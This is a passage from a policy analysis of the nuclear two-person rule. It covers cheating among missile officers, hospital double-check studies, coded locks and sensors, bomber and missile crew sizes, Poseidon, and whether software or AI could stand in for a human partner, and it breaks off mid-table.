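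Everyone faced the same pressures. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers felt they needed 100, because commanders sometimes decided promotions on the scores alone. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. Garamone reported in *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force* that the Air Force Secretary, Deborah Lee James, had already heard from missile crews that the demand for perfection caused "undue stress and fear". The investigators also faulted commanders, who preached integrity while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. The Air Force removed nine of them, and the wing commander resigned.

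The cheating at Malmstrom is strong evidence that the same incentives can keep many partners silent at once. It also weakened one of the Air Force's checks on a partner's competence, because a perfect score no longer showed that the officer knew the material. However, cheating on a classroom test is different from ignoring a wrong act at a launch console, and Wilson said the scandal had never put the force's safety or security at risk. Holmes also found no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases, although a reporter at the briefing doubted that his team had asked people there directly.

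### Coercion and collusion

The Malmstrom officers had drifted into protecting one another. Criminals sometimes defeat two-person control deliberately, and bank and vault robberies are the best-documented examples. Pedersen begins his history of two-person control with the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew only part of the combination. Six armed men threatened to kill both guards, both gave in, and the robbers left with three tons of gold. Another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had been helping the robbers.

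Splitting the combination between two guards protected the vault against one dishonest guard. The dishonest employee was somebody else, and both guards were apparently honest, but that did not help because the robbers could frighten them both at once.

After the 2004 Belfast robbery, one of the two coerced bank officials stood trial for conspiracy and was acquitted. A bank loses its money whether the official who opens the vault is protecting his family or is in on the plan, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which happened.

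Pedersen concludes that two-person control is not foolproof, and two robberies cannot support a much stronger conclusion. He chose them because the control failed, so they cannot show how many thieves it has deterred. A nuclear site also has armed guards, and an attacker who wanted a Minuteman launch would normally have to reach the second crew as well. But the robberies do identify a weakness in the control, because a second person of the same kind adds little protection against a threat that can sway both partners.

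### What hospitals have measured

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from inquiries and robberies, because the number of successful checks is unknown. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them, and researchers have come closer to a rate there by comparing the results with those of one nurse working alone.

Kruse and colleagues (1992), in *Administering Restricted Medications in Hospital*, compared nurses giving medication alone with nurses giving it in pairs. They ran a crossover trial on Australian wards for older patients, so each ward used both systems in turn. Nurses working alone made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses, and pairs made 2.12. The second nurse prevented a little more than a quarter of the errors, or roughly one for every 1,200 doses.

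In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass, Elder and colleagues planted errors in a simulation in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses cared for a patient, using either a single or a double check. Every nurse in the double-check group noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 percent in the single-check group. Only 33 percent of the double-check group and 9 percent of the single-check group noticed a dangerous dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. A simple program could have caught that error by calculating the correct dose. The sample was small and the estimates are imprecise.

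Results from working hospitals are less encouraging. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence to say that two nurses did better than one. Few of the studies recorded whether the second nurse checked independently.

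In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) recorded whether nurses checked each other's work independently. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. They counted a check as independent if the first nurse didn't influence the second, and as "primed" if the first nurse shared information that might sway the second, for example by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check on 92.5 percent of these and an independent check on 36 doses, or 1 percent.

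Where policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Where the check was optional, the odds were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do one, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen, or careful nurses may choose to check more often. The study was observational, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also observed too few independent checks to show how well they work.

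A launch officer who checks the codes after hearing a partner announce that they match is doing a primed check. The hospital results suggest that primed checks add little, and that people do them without meaning to even when they comply with the rule. These results apply only roughly to nuclear work, where crews are less rushed and rehearse more. But nurses see real errors often enough to stay alert for them, while a nuclear technician may go a whole career without seeing an unauthorized act, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

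### The checks nobody records

Publicized failures may make human partners look worse than they are, because nobody opens an inquiry when a technician picks up the wrong part and puts it down after his partner points out the mistake. Crews have moved nuclear weapons for decades, and the committee's chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said that no breach of procedure as serious as the Minot flight had happened before. The Defense Science Board likewise thought that the people responsible for nuclear weapons had performed competently for decades before standards slipped. The rule may therefore have prevented many errors that outsiders will never hear about.

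The objection rules out using Minot or Malmstrom to estimate how often partners fail, but many failures leave no record either. According to KSL, one of the Minot officers disciplined over the blast door in 2013 admitted doing the same thing many times without getting caught. The Malmstrom cheating may have lasted two years before anyone outside the ring acted on it. If the Barksdale towing crew had been as casual as the crews at Minot, the warheads would have stayed missing for longer.

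Inspections did not fill the gap in 2007, as they should have. Raaberg found no clear warning in 12 major inspections of Minot's bomb wing since 1996. He noted that units trained their best team to meet the inspectors and kept the others out of sight. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told senators the inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness.

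Surprise tests are more informative because nobody can prepare a team for them. In one on June 25, 2007, Minot's evaluators watched a two-person crew enter a storage shelter and check the missiles, and the crew failed. Nine weeks later, its sergeant was doing the same job on the team that towed out the six warheads.

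## Devices that already do part of the partner's work

Nuclear forces have never relied on partners alone. Coded locks, tamper seals, double-locked stores and sensors inside the weapon all do work that would otherwise fall to a second person, and some work even where a partner would be no use. Automated checks therefore have more than sixty years of precedent, although that precedent covers some of the partner's functions much better than others.

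### Coded locks

Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wanted coded locks to do more than any partner could. Pedersen quotes the four aims in Wiesner's 1962 memorandum:

1. to protect weapons against "an individual psychotic";
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces at times of high tension or in combat;
4. to make sure that nobody could use a weapon that an organized group or a foreign power had seized.

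The two-person rule addresses the first aim directly. It helps less with the third, because if a unit has decided to fire without orders, the partner may well agree. It does almost nothing for the fourth, because thieves would not follow it. A coded lock can work in both cases because the people holding the weapon do not have the code, which the unit's superiors release only with a valid order. In effect, the power to refuse moves from the second person at the weapon to a distant command post.

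Land-based missiles follow the same principle. Under the latest published design criteria, a 2020 manual amended by the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023), the launch system as a whole must not contain enough information to generate a launch until an emergency action message (the coded order from higher command) arrives. Two launch officers who conspired would still lack information that only higher command could supply.

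People still have to set the codes, and one person who knew a whole code would be almost as dangerous as one person alone with an unlocked weapon. Early designers therefore applied the two-person rule to setting and entering the codes. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on the "split-knowledge" arrangement, in which one person set half of a new code and another person set the rest. According to the Brookings study he also used, the idea of the coded lock goes back to 1958, and early versions were ordinary combination locks that took two separate codes. Later versions were electromechanical, and a two-person team could enter the codes through a portable box.

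A lock also depends on the institution that sets its code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and nuclear safety expert, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and missiles, worried that the codes might not be available in an emergency. He said the command set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force disputes this, and told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the locks gave no protection for years because commanders feared false refusals (stopping a correct and authorized act) more than false acceptances (allowing an act that the lock should have stopped).

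Under U.S. Air Force criteria, the lock must block attempts to arm or launch a weapon but must never stop a crew from making the weapon safe again before launch or release. The second requirement limits the harm that a faulty lock can do. The lock must also show a lasting sign of any attack on it, which only authorized personnel can clear, so it does a little of the partner's noticing and reporting. But like the launch officers' sealed card, it provides no check on the order behind a valid code.

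### Seals and double locks

A tamper seal can replace some of a partner's watching. It covers a component around the clock, with none of a person's lapses of attention, but it cannot stop anyone and reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction of 2013, a unit that found a broken or altered seal had to investigate, report the event and keep control of the system until it had resolved the matter. The unit could reseal the part only after checking that the weapon system was intact.

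The same instruction allowed only two-person teams to install seals and verify that they were intact. A seal fitted by one person alone would be only as reliable as that person's honesty. When two people fit it, the next team can rely on the judgment they made then, without having watched what happened in between.

A dual-lock system, which nobody can open alone, can remove the need for a two-person team. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), which governs work on warheads at the department's own sites, requires a two-person team in the area whenever a nuclear explosive "is not protected by a dual-lock system" or by another security system that the department's safety study group has evaluated.

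Locks can replace the team here because nobody is working inside. With no procedure to follow or colleague to observe, the partner would only have to keep lone individuals out, and a well-locked door does that at least as reliably as a person. The team must be present when the locks are opened.

Another rule in the same order divides a single check among people, instruments and locks. It covers test assemblies that contain conventional explosive and an imitation of a weapon's nuclear core. Before technicians at a weapons plant put one together, they must use a radiation detector to confirm that a realistic imitation core contains no radioactive material. The detector supplies better evidence than eyesight could, but the department still requires a two-person team to take or observe the measurement. From then until assembly, either a two-person team or a double lock may guard the part.

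The U.S. Department of Energy also adjusts how closely partners must watch each other. When a weapon is especially vulnerable to mistakes or deliberate acts, a department order requires "person-to-person coverage", which means that nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon and both partners must observe every operation. Someone reads each step aloud before the workers perform it, and the workers record its completion before going on.

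During assembly, the two people can stop watching each other constantly once the weapon cannot detonate without special coded signals or the physical conditions of a real delivery. After that, a looser arrangement called zone coverage is enough, in which two qualified people must still be in a position to detect a wrong act and respond to it. Disassembly follows the reverse order. The weapon's own safety devices can therefore replace constant mutual observation, but not the second person.

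Under the order, the department may authorize "other means" of achieving the same close coverage if they pass a safety evaluation. The order gives no examples, but an automated check could in principle qualify.

### Physical conditions and human intent

Some checks are built into the weapon itself. An environmental sensing device prevents a warhead from arming until it detects the physical conditions of a real launch or drop. Those conditions do not occur in a storage vault, so the device keeps a stored weapon from arming even when no one is watching it.

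Guided weapons also check where they are going. Under the U.S. Air Force criteria, a guided missile must validate its navigation before it can detonate, to ensure that it will reach an authorized target. If the validation fails, the missile must prevent a nuclear yield. A guided bomb performs this check after leaving the aircraft, when the crew can no longer intervene.

This is probably the clearest existing case of an automated check that can block the final step after everyone involved has agreed to it. It draws on its own evidence, and its published error limit requires the chance of a mistaken go-ahead to be below one in a thousand per missile. The rules for human partners set no comparable figure. However, the check tests only whether the weapon will reach its assigned target, not whether that target was the right one.

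Designers also use a separate signal, the prearm command, to show that the crew intends to use this weapon now. A valid code shows only that someone entitled to permit the weapon's use has done so, and the sensors show only that a launch or drop has happened. The criteria require the prearm command to be separate from authorization and to indicate human intent unambiguously.

The separate signal is partly a safeguard against accidents. Fire, lightning or a short circuit can send stray power through a weapon's wiring, and if power alone were enough, an accident could have the same effect as a deliberate command. Designers therefore use a distinctive pattern that stray energy is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The chance of sending the command inadvertently must be below one in a million for each aircraft or other delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. For aircraft, safety analysts must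 assume that somebody has already opened the coded lock, so they cannot count on it to make up for a weak intent signal.

The other reason is to keep the decision with a person. The 1994 edition of the criteria, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems*, explained this more fully than the current one does. It allowed software to enforce the need for consent on some aircraft, but only an action by the crew could originate the consent signal. The crew, not the aircraft's weapons software, also had to supply the information that defined the prearm command. If a program could produce the consent signal unaided, the signal would no longer be proof that a person had made the decision.

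The 1994 edition also required new input from a crew member before each release, or each series of releases on one group of targets. The stated purpose was to "preclude the automated delivery of numerous weapons" after a single act of consent. The current edition still requires human intent for each target, but it is slightly more permissive because a crew that consents after reaching a set point or region may leave that consent in force.

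### Controls that need two operators

Other devices make the second person harder to do without. For land-based missiles, the U.S. Air Force required in 1994 that at least two people actively cooperate to command a launch, "even after all secure codes are available". The coded lock therefore did not replace the second officer, because once the codes arrived, it no longer guarded against one person acting alone.

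The current rule, which is shorter, requires the system's design to prevent any one operator from sending the authorization and launch command. The 2020 manual had "authorization or launch command", and the September 2023 memorandum changed "or" to "and". Read strictly, the older wording required the design to stop a lone operator from sending either command, while the newer wording might require it only to stop one operator from sending both. Under either version, one person cannot launch a missile alone. The memorandum does not explain the change, and it was due to lapse after a year unless the U.S. Air Force incorporated it into the manual, so the older wording may be back in force.

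Before authorized nuclear actions begin, the design must also ensure that no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts are enough to authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. The chain of missed checks at Minot shows why the design must allow for two people failing. But this requirement covers only *independent* errors, and partners who share a false belief or a bad habit do not fail independently.

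Missile launch centers also monitor one another through their equipment. If anybody tries to operate the launch control system, every launch control point on the ground must receive a visible and audible alarm that continues until the operators reset it. Each control point must be able to block the action if somebody issues an unauthorized critical signal. The equipment detects and reports the attempt automatically, and the crews at the other sites decide whether to intervene.

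In aircraft with more than one crew member, the equivalent safeguard is the consent function, a control that must be active before the crew can prearm or release a weapon. The criteria require separate controls, far enough apart that crew members have to operate them independently. This gives a second person the opportunity to refuse, as the two keys in a launch center do. If the crew withdraws consent to prearm, the system pauses its current operation and prevents release until the crew restores consent.

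The one exception is for multi-crew aircraft that the Air Force intends one person to use in combat. Such an aircraft must allow that person to give consent alone, provided that somebody sets a bypass before flight. Nobody can start the bypass in the air, so a lone crew member cannot decide during a mission that one person is enough.

### The pilot who flies alone

The single-seat fighter is the strongest precedent for doing without a second person, because one pilot has charge of a live nuclear weapon and the means of delivering it, with nobody else aboard to object.

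The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) allowed a specific safety rule to waive the two-person requirement, and named "alert fly" as the exception. It did not define the phrase, which presumably covers armed aircraft that take off after standing on alert.

Such exceptions need high-level approval. Under a later manual from the U.S. Department of Defense (2014), a safety group examines the weapon system, observes representative operations and drafts the rules. Members who disagree can attach a minority opinion. The Joint Staff and the Department of Energy review the draft, and an under secretary of defense approves or rejects it. People outside the cockpit therefore use a formal study to decide in advance where a lone pilot is acceptable.

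A pilot on nuclear alert could enter the no-lone zone around the aircraft only with the crew chief, according to *Two man principle*, a post by Rasimus (1999) to a military aviation newsgroup. He wrote that two-person control lasted until the national command authority released the weapons for use. A newsgroup post is weak evidence of official procedure, but this one is consistent with the published rules, which apply the two-person requirement to loaded aircraft except in flight.

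In flight, several things replace parts of what a partner would do:

- **The coded lock.** While it remains closed, a pilot who decided to use the weapon without orders could not do so. The published criteria do not specify when it opens.
- **The release lock.** This mechanical lock holds the weapon on the aircraft, and unlocking it takes two separate human actions. One pilot can perform both, so the requirement protects against a slip of the hand much better than against a bad decision.
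- **Warnings.** The aircraft must alert the pilot if the release lock opens, or the weapon prearms or releases, without a command. It must also do so if the weapon's safe state is in doubt. These alerts help an honest pilot catch a fault, but they do not restrain a dishonest one.
- **Checks after release.** The environmental sensors still have to register a real delivery, and a guided bomb still has to pass its navigation check.

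While the release lock is closed, the chance of an accidental release must be below one in a million for each weapon station over the system's lifetime. Once somebody opens the lock, the limit is one in a thousand for each unlocking. The two limits are not directly comparable because they cover different periods, but designers clearly expect the lock to provide most of the protection.

Nothing on this list would catch a pilot who misread an order. The U.S. Department of Defense did not allow anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency that justified breaking other safety rules. But that rule is an instruction to the pilot, and the criteria do not require a device or another person to read the message as well.

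No device makes up for doubts about the pilot's character, either. A fully certified partner on a two-person team apparently compensates for a colleague's incomplete screening, but a fighter's locks and sensors do not. That would explain why the Air Force bars pilots with only interim certification from flying a fighter loaded with nuclear weapons.

The single-seat fighter shows only that the United States accepts one person in control of a nuclear weapon when locks limit what that person can do and others have supervised everything up to takeoff. No machine on the aircraft judges the pilot's actions, so the example is not evidence that a machine can judge a colleague's actions.

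### What devices have not taken over

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) ranks the ways of preventing an accidental detonation. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then building in a physical safeguard, then administrative measures, such as procedures for people to follow. A two-person team is largely an administrative measure, so a device that did the same job would rank higher.

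The U.S. Department of Energy requires protection against deliberate unauthorized detonation to combine technical measures with administrative ones, such as personnel security. A better lock could reduce the work people have to do, but it could not satisfy the requirement alone.

Devices have largely taken over keeping lone people away from stored weapons and recording access to sealed parts. Like a human partner, they can also prevent a weapon's use, since it can remain locked or fail to arm regardless of what the people around it want. They detect and report some events, but only those that designers specified in advance, such as a broken seal or an unexpected launch signal.

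People still do the work that has no such simple test. In a warhead plant, both partners have to follow a written procedure and notice when the other is taking a wrong step. In a launch center, two officers still authenticate the message. People are also still accountable for the result, and launch centers and most multi-crew aircraft still require a second person's consent.

All of these devices can block a step, but none can give the consent that the rules require from a person. An automated partner that blocked a step until it had made its own comparison would extend a practice that the Air Force and the Department of Energy already accept. An automated partner that turned the second launch key would depart from that practice, because the design criteria call for more than one operator. An uncrewed aircraft would also need a person elsewhere to supply the human intent.

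Software that watched a technician's work would be newer still, and the U.S. Department of Energy would probably treat it cautiously, judging by its rules for test equipment. The equipment's design must make it impossible for software to bypass a safety feature. When software puts a component into a safe state, technicians must also verify that state by a separate method that does not use software before they rely on it. The department requires this check even though telling whether a component is in a safe state is much simpler than telling whether a colleague has just made a mistake.

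## Smaller crews and optionally crewed bombers

Locks, seals and sensors have taken over some of the partner's work without replacing the partner. Removing the partner would be a much bigger change, and the US Air Force has announced no plan to cut nuclear bomber or missile launch crews below two people.

The effect on the two-person rule depends on how far a crew shrinks. If two people remain, the rule can work as before, but with less margin for absence or fatigue. If one remains, a machine would have to do whatever checking that person cannot do alone. If nobody is aboard, the people who must agree are somewhere else, and it matters where they are and when they consent. Recent American proposals for smaller crews have all kept two people aboard.

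### The B-21's two seats

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that will carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The program has included the option of flying it without a crew from the start, when it was called the Long Range Strike Bomber. The Pentagon's Inspector General audited the program in September 2015, and the defense news site TWZ obtained a heavily redacted copy of the audit. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* quotes one of the few legible requirements, that the bomber be "capable of manned and unmanned operations". In a memo attached to the audit, the Office of the Secretary of Defense used the same phrase when it directed the Air Force to develop the aircraft.

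Senior officers were less keen on flying without a crew. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said in September 2016 that he planned to have a crew on the B-21. According to *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016), he liked having a person aboard "very much", particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Randall Walden, who managed the program, said unmanned flight was a stated requirement and the open question was when to add it.

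General Kowalski said in *Nary a Binary Issue*, an older Air & Space Forces Magazine article, that he had seen no good argument that leaving the crew out would help in a global strike mission. He doubted that artificial intelligence could reliably bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft home from a chaotic environment. According to Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*, Paul Scharre, an analyst of military autonomy, said in 2017 that nobody in the US defense community seemed to be promoting nuclear drone bombers, though other countries might be less hesitant.

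The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *B-21 Raider* continues to describe the bomber as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", but TWZ judged in November 2025 that fully uncrewed flight still seemed "very aspirational".

That month the debate shifted to who should fill the two seats. Aviation Week reported on a memo dated August 15, 2025, in which General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in weapons and sensors. The earlier plan was for two pilots. Bussiere argued that the aircraft needed a wider mix of skills, including electronic warfare, battle management and replanning in combat.

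Critics worried mainly about endurance. On the older B-2, which also has a crew of two, one pilot flies alone while the other rests on a camp bed behind the seats. The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025) notes that the longest B-2 sortie lasted more than 44 hours. A weapon systems officer on such a flight would almost certainly have to fly the aircraft some of the time.

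The Air Force decided on July 9, 2026, that the B-21 will fly with two pilots. Its announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, gives little explanation beyond the claim that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile". Some weapon systems officers will retrain as pilots so that the bomber force keeps their combat experience. In *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, Trevithick (2026) considers it unclear whether the single-pilot idea might return.

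Both proposals kept two people aboard, so neither tested the two-person rule. A weapon systems officer can withhold consent to arm a weapon just as well as a second pilot can, if the two crew members have separate controls, as the Air Force's design criteria require. Using the preflight bypass, which lets one person consent alone, would test the rule, but the Air Force has announced no plan to use it on the B-21.

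The B-21 has a crew of two, the same as the B-2 it replaces, and the B-52, which usually carries five, should stay in service through 2050. But the Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s, about five times the number of B-2s, so nuclear bombers with no spare crew members will become much more common. If one of the two pilots falls ill in flight, nobody else aboard can take over that pilot's part in the consent.

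### Fewer launch centers for a new missile

The Air Force expects to start replacing Minuteman with the Sentinel missile in the early 2030s. Sentinel will change the number of launch crews more than their size. Air Force Global Strike Command states on its web page about the missile that launch crews "consisting of two officers" will continue to stand alert around the clock.

Under the Sentinel plan, crews will work in fewer launch control centers. The Electric's *Sentinel work continuing; officials considering local impact* (2026), a local report from Montana, describes a plan for eight centers in each wing's 150-silo missile field, down from 15. That would make 24 centers across the three wings. This matches Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 8*, which reported that the Air Force planned for at least 24 and that better cables might let it roughly halve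 the present 45.

With two officers in each center, the number on alert at any moment would fall from 90 to 48. The number may be higher. Lieutenant Colonel John Mayer, who leads preparations for Sentinel at Malmstrom, told The Electric that each center might have more personnel than a Minuteman site, but he did not specify whether the extra people would be launch officers. Each wing will also have a command center on its main base, which Minuteman wings lack.

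A wing with fewer crews could still have more of them monitoring each missile. Each wing now has three isolated networks, each linking one squadron's five crews. Sentinel will connect the whole wing, and Mayer said everyone across the missile field would be able to see and operate the system. Eight crews could then notice an unauthorized launch attempt, compared with five today.

The effect on refusals depends on how many crews must vote for a launch, and the Air Force has not published Sentinel's voting rules. If two crews' votes were still enough, blocking an order would require seven of the eight crews to refuse, compared with four of five now. These changes could matter as much as removing one officer from a console, although every center would still comply with the two-person rule.

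The Air Force has also tried larger launch crews, introducing three-person crews on 72-hour shifts in 2007, partly to reduce driving to remote sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Shift Model for Missileers* reports that the Air Force later returned to two people and 24-hour alerts because the benefits of the longer shifts did not outweigh the risks.

### When the last person consents

Launching an uncrewed Minuteman missile does not break the two-person rule, because the rule applies to what people do, such as opening a vault, authenticating an order or turning a key, and they have done all of this by the time the missile leaves its silo. A nuclear cruise missile is in effect a small uncrewed aircraft, and the Air Force plans to arm the B-21 and the B-52 with a new one. The rule covers the people who load the missile and the crew who release it, but not its flight after release.

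The two-person rule could apply to the launch of an uncrewed bomber much as it does to a missile launch. Two officers would authenticate the order and consent to the strike, and the bomber would then take off for a fixed target. Such a bomber would still raise many questions about safety and reliability.

However, a bomber used like this would lose much of what distinguishes it from a missile. A crewed bomber can take off during a crisis, wait for orders and turn back. If an uncrewed one did the same, a person or a machine would have to decide during the flight whether to arm and release the weapon. The rule could require two people on the ground to consent over a radio link, although whether a distant officer can do a partner's job is a separate problem. They would know only what they received over the link, and an enemy would try to cut it.

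The safe design would keep the weapon locked if the link failed. A commander who feared losing the link early in a war might prefer to program conditions under which the bomber could attack without further orders. Software would then have to determine whether those conditions had arisen, much as the captain of B-59 had to judge whether he was under attack. Two people might approve the conditions beforehand, but neither would be checking the attack when it happened.

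A bomber crew that leaves its consent in force already creates a short gap of this kind, but a crew on board can still withdraw consent.

An uncrewed bomber, unlike a single-seat fighter, has no pilot who could misuse the weapon. The risk of a lone insider would move to the control station and to the people who write and load the software. Mechanics and weapons loaders on the ground would still need partners.

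### Russia's Poseidon

Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone, shows why the timing of consent matters. It is about 24 meters long, with a nuclear reactor and probably a two-megaton warhead, and a submarine carries it to sea. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the drone's reactor had then run for a time. According to Russian military blogs cited in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026), the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, left for sea trials on August 17, 2026.

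The public does not know how autonomous Poseidon is. In *Poseidon*, a brief for the Hertie School, Lemmer (2022) describes two possibilities. The weapon may be a very large torpedo that heads straight for a city chosen before launch, or it may be able to roam the oceans for months, in contact with Russian command, until it receives an order to attack.

If Poseidon is a torpedo, the people who consent are on the submarine and in the chain of command above it, as with a missile. But an intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. At its likely top speed of about 70 knots, Poseidon would need more than three days to cover the 10,000 kilometers that Nilsen gives as its range. Two officers could correctly authenticate an order on Monday and want to cancel it after a ceasefire on Wednesday. A second person at launch is little protection against a valid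 order that later becomes a mistake. Lemmer lists as an open question whether anyone can recall the weapon.

If Poseidon waits at sea for orders, its software must authenticate the order to attack alone, a job that two officers do in an American launch center. Two people might check the order before transmission, but nobody would be aboard the vehicle to notice that something was wrong.

Mönch's trade press article *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead* goes further, arguing that because remote control signals travel poorly through water, the drone would have to act autonomously in everything, "presumably" including a nuclear attack. That does not follow, because although poor communications rule out continuous steering from shore, a torpedo can also run without contact by following a route that people chose. These accounts give no evidence that Poseidon can decide for itself to start an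 attack.

Russia's reasons for building Poseidon may explain why the United States has felt less pressure to remove crews. When Putin presented Poseidon in 2018, he said American missile defenses threatened the value of Russia's nuclear force. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries unsure whether their weapons would survive a first strike may accept more risk from automation, including autonomous delivery vehicles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a similar argument about AI but concedes that there is too little evidence yet to test it empirically. Poseidon fits the theory, though a single case cannot confirm it. If the theory is right, losing confidence in its submarines or missiles might lead the United States to reconsider uncrewed nuclear aircraft.

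### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

Governments have tried to reassure the public about automation by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states.

| State | Occasion | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review, May 2026 | "A human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
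| Russia | Report to the same review, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Weapon systems under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| United Kingdom | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all critical actions |
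| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

None of these commitments specifies how many people must take part. The American one refers to "a human", and the Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase requires only that a human operator select and authorize specific targets. The Arms Control Association says that the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on common definitions and that the major ones are not in active talks on how to apply the principle.

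The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report promised one "in all cases" but, as quoted by the association, dropped the reference to all critical actions. The older text made it clearer that a person must take part in each important step, though one person per step would have satisfied it.

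US law comes closer to protecting the second person. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act, states that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapon systems, through the validation of messages from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

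The two-person rule is plainly a nuclear safeguard, so an official could argue that replacing a launch officer with a weaker AI check would violate this policy. But the argument would fail if the replacement worked as well as the officer. The policy also covers only AI, so it would not stop the Air Force from cutting a crew to one person without adding automation, or perhaps from using a simple program that compares codes. One person can also perform several "positive human actions", as a fighter pilot does when unlocking and releasing a bomb.

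Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, identifies a related weakness in the pledges. He imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human would technically be in the loop, but would have only the information the machine supplied. Lin therefore prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

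The same thing could happen below the president. Suppose software compared the codes in a launch message and one officer then turned a single key. This would keep the American pledge, because one person would have made the decision and another would have carried it out. But it would break the two-person rule, because only the software could stop that officer from acting alone.

When American generals have discussed human control of nuclear weapons, they have mostly meant control by the president. At a 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Major General Ty Neuman wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, with a human checking that the transmitted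 data were right. This check resembles a partner's job under the two-person rule, but Neuman did not mention a second person.

The Soviet Union may have built a system, called Perimeter, that would have let duty officers launch nuclear weapons without most of the people who would normally check them. According to former officers, once somebody activated the system in a crisis, its sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system waited about 15 minutes to an hour and, if no order to halt arrived, passed launch authority straight to duty officers in a bunker. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note that a human would still have made the final decision, but without the normal layers of command. Accounts differ on how automated Perimeter was and whether the Soviet Union ever put it into service.

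International pledges about human control do little to keep a second officer at an American launch console, because the Air Force could drop its two-person requirement without breaking the US promise to keep a human in the loop.

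## What software can verify

Before the Air Force could replace a second officer with software, somebody would have to verify that the software did the officer's job. Verification means showing that something meets a stated requirement, and the first difficulty is writing that requirement. Air Force rules require a human partner to detect incorrect acts and unauthorized procedures promptly, and the partner learns what those terms cover through training and experience. For software, a programmer would have to specify which acts and procedures count.

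The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to state explicitly what the system will do. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) likewise tells developers to write safety requirements that are complete, consistent, correct and verifiable. The current regulations' description of the partner's job does not meet that standard, because nobody has listed every act that would count as incorrect.

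### Sorting the partner's tasks

Some parts of the job have an exact definition, some depend on recognizing what a person is doing, and some are open-ended.

| Task | A possible requirement | How to show that software meets it |
|---|---|---|
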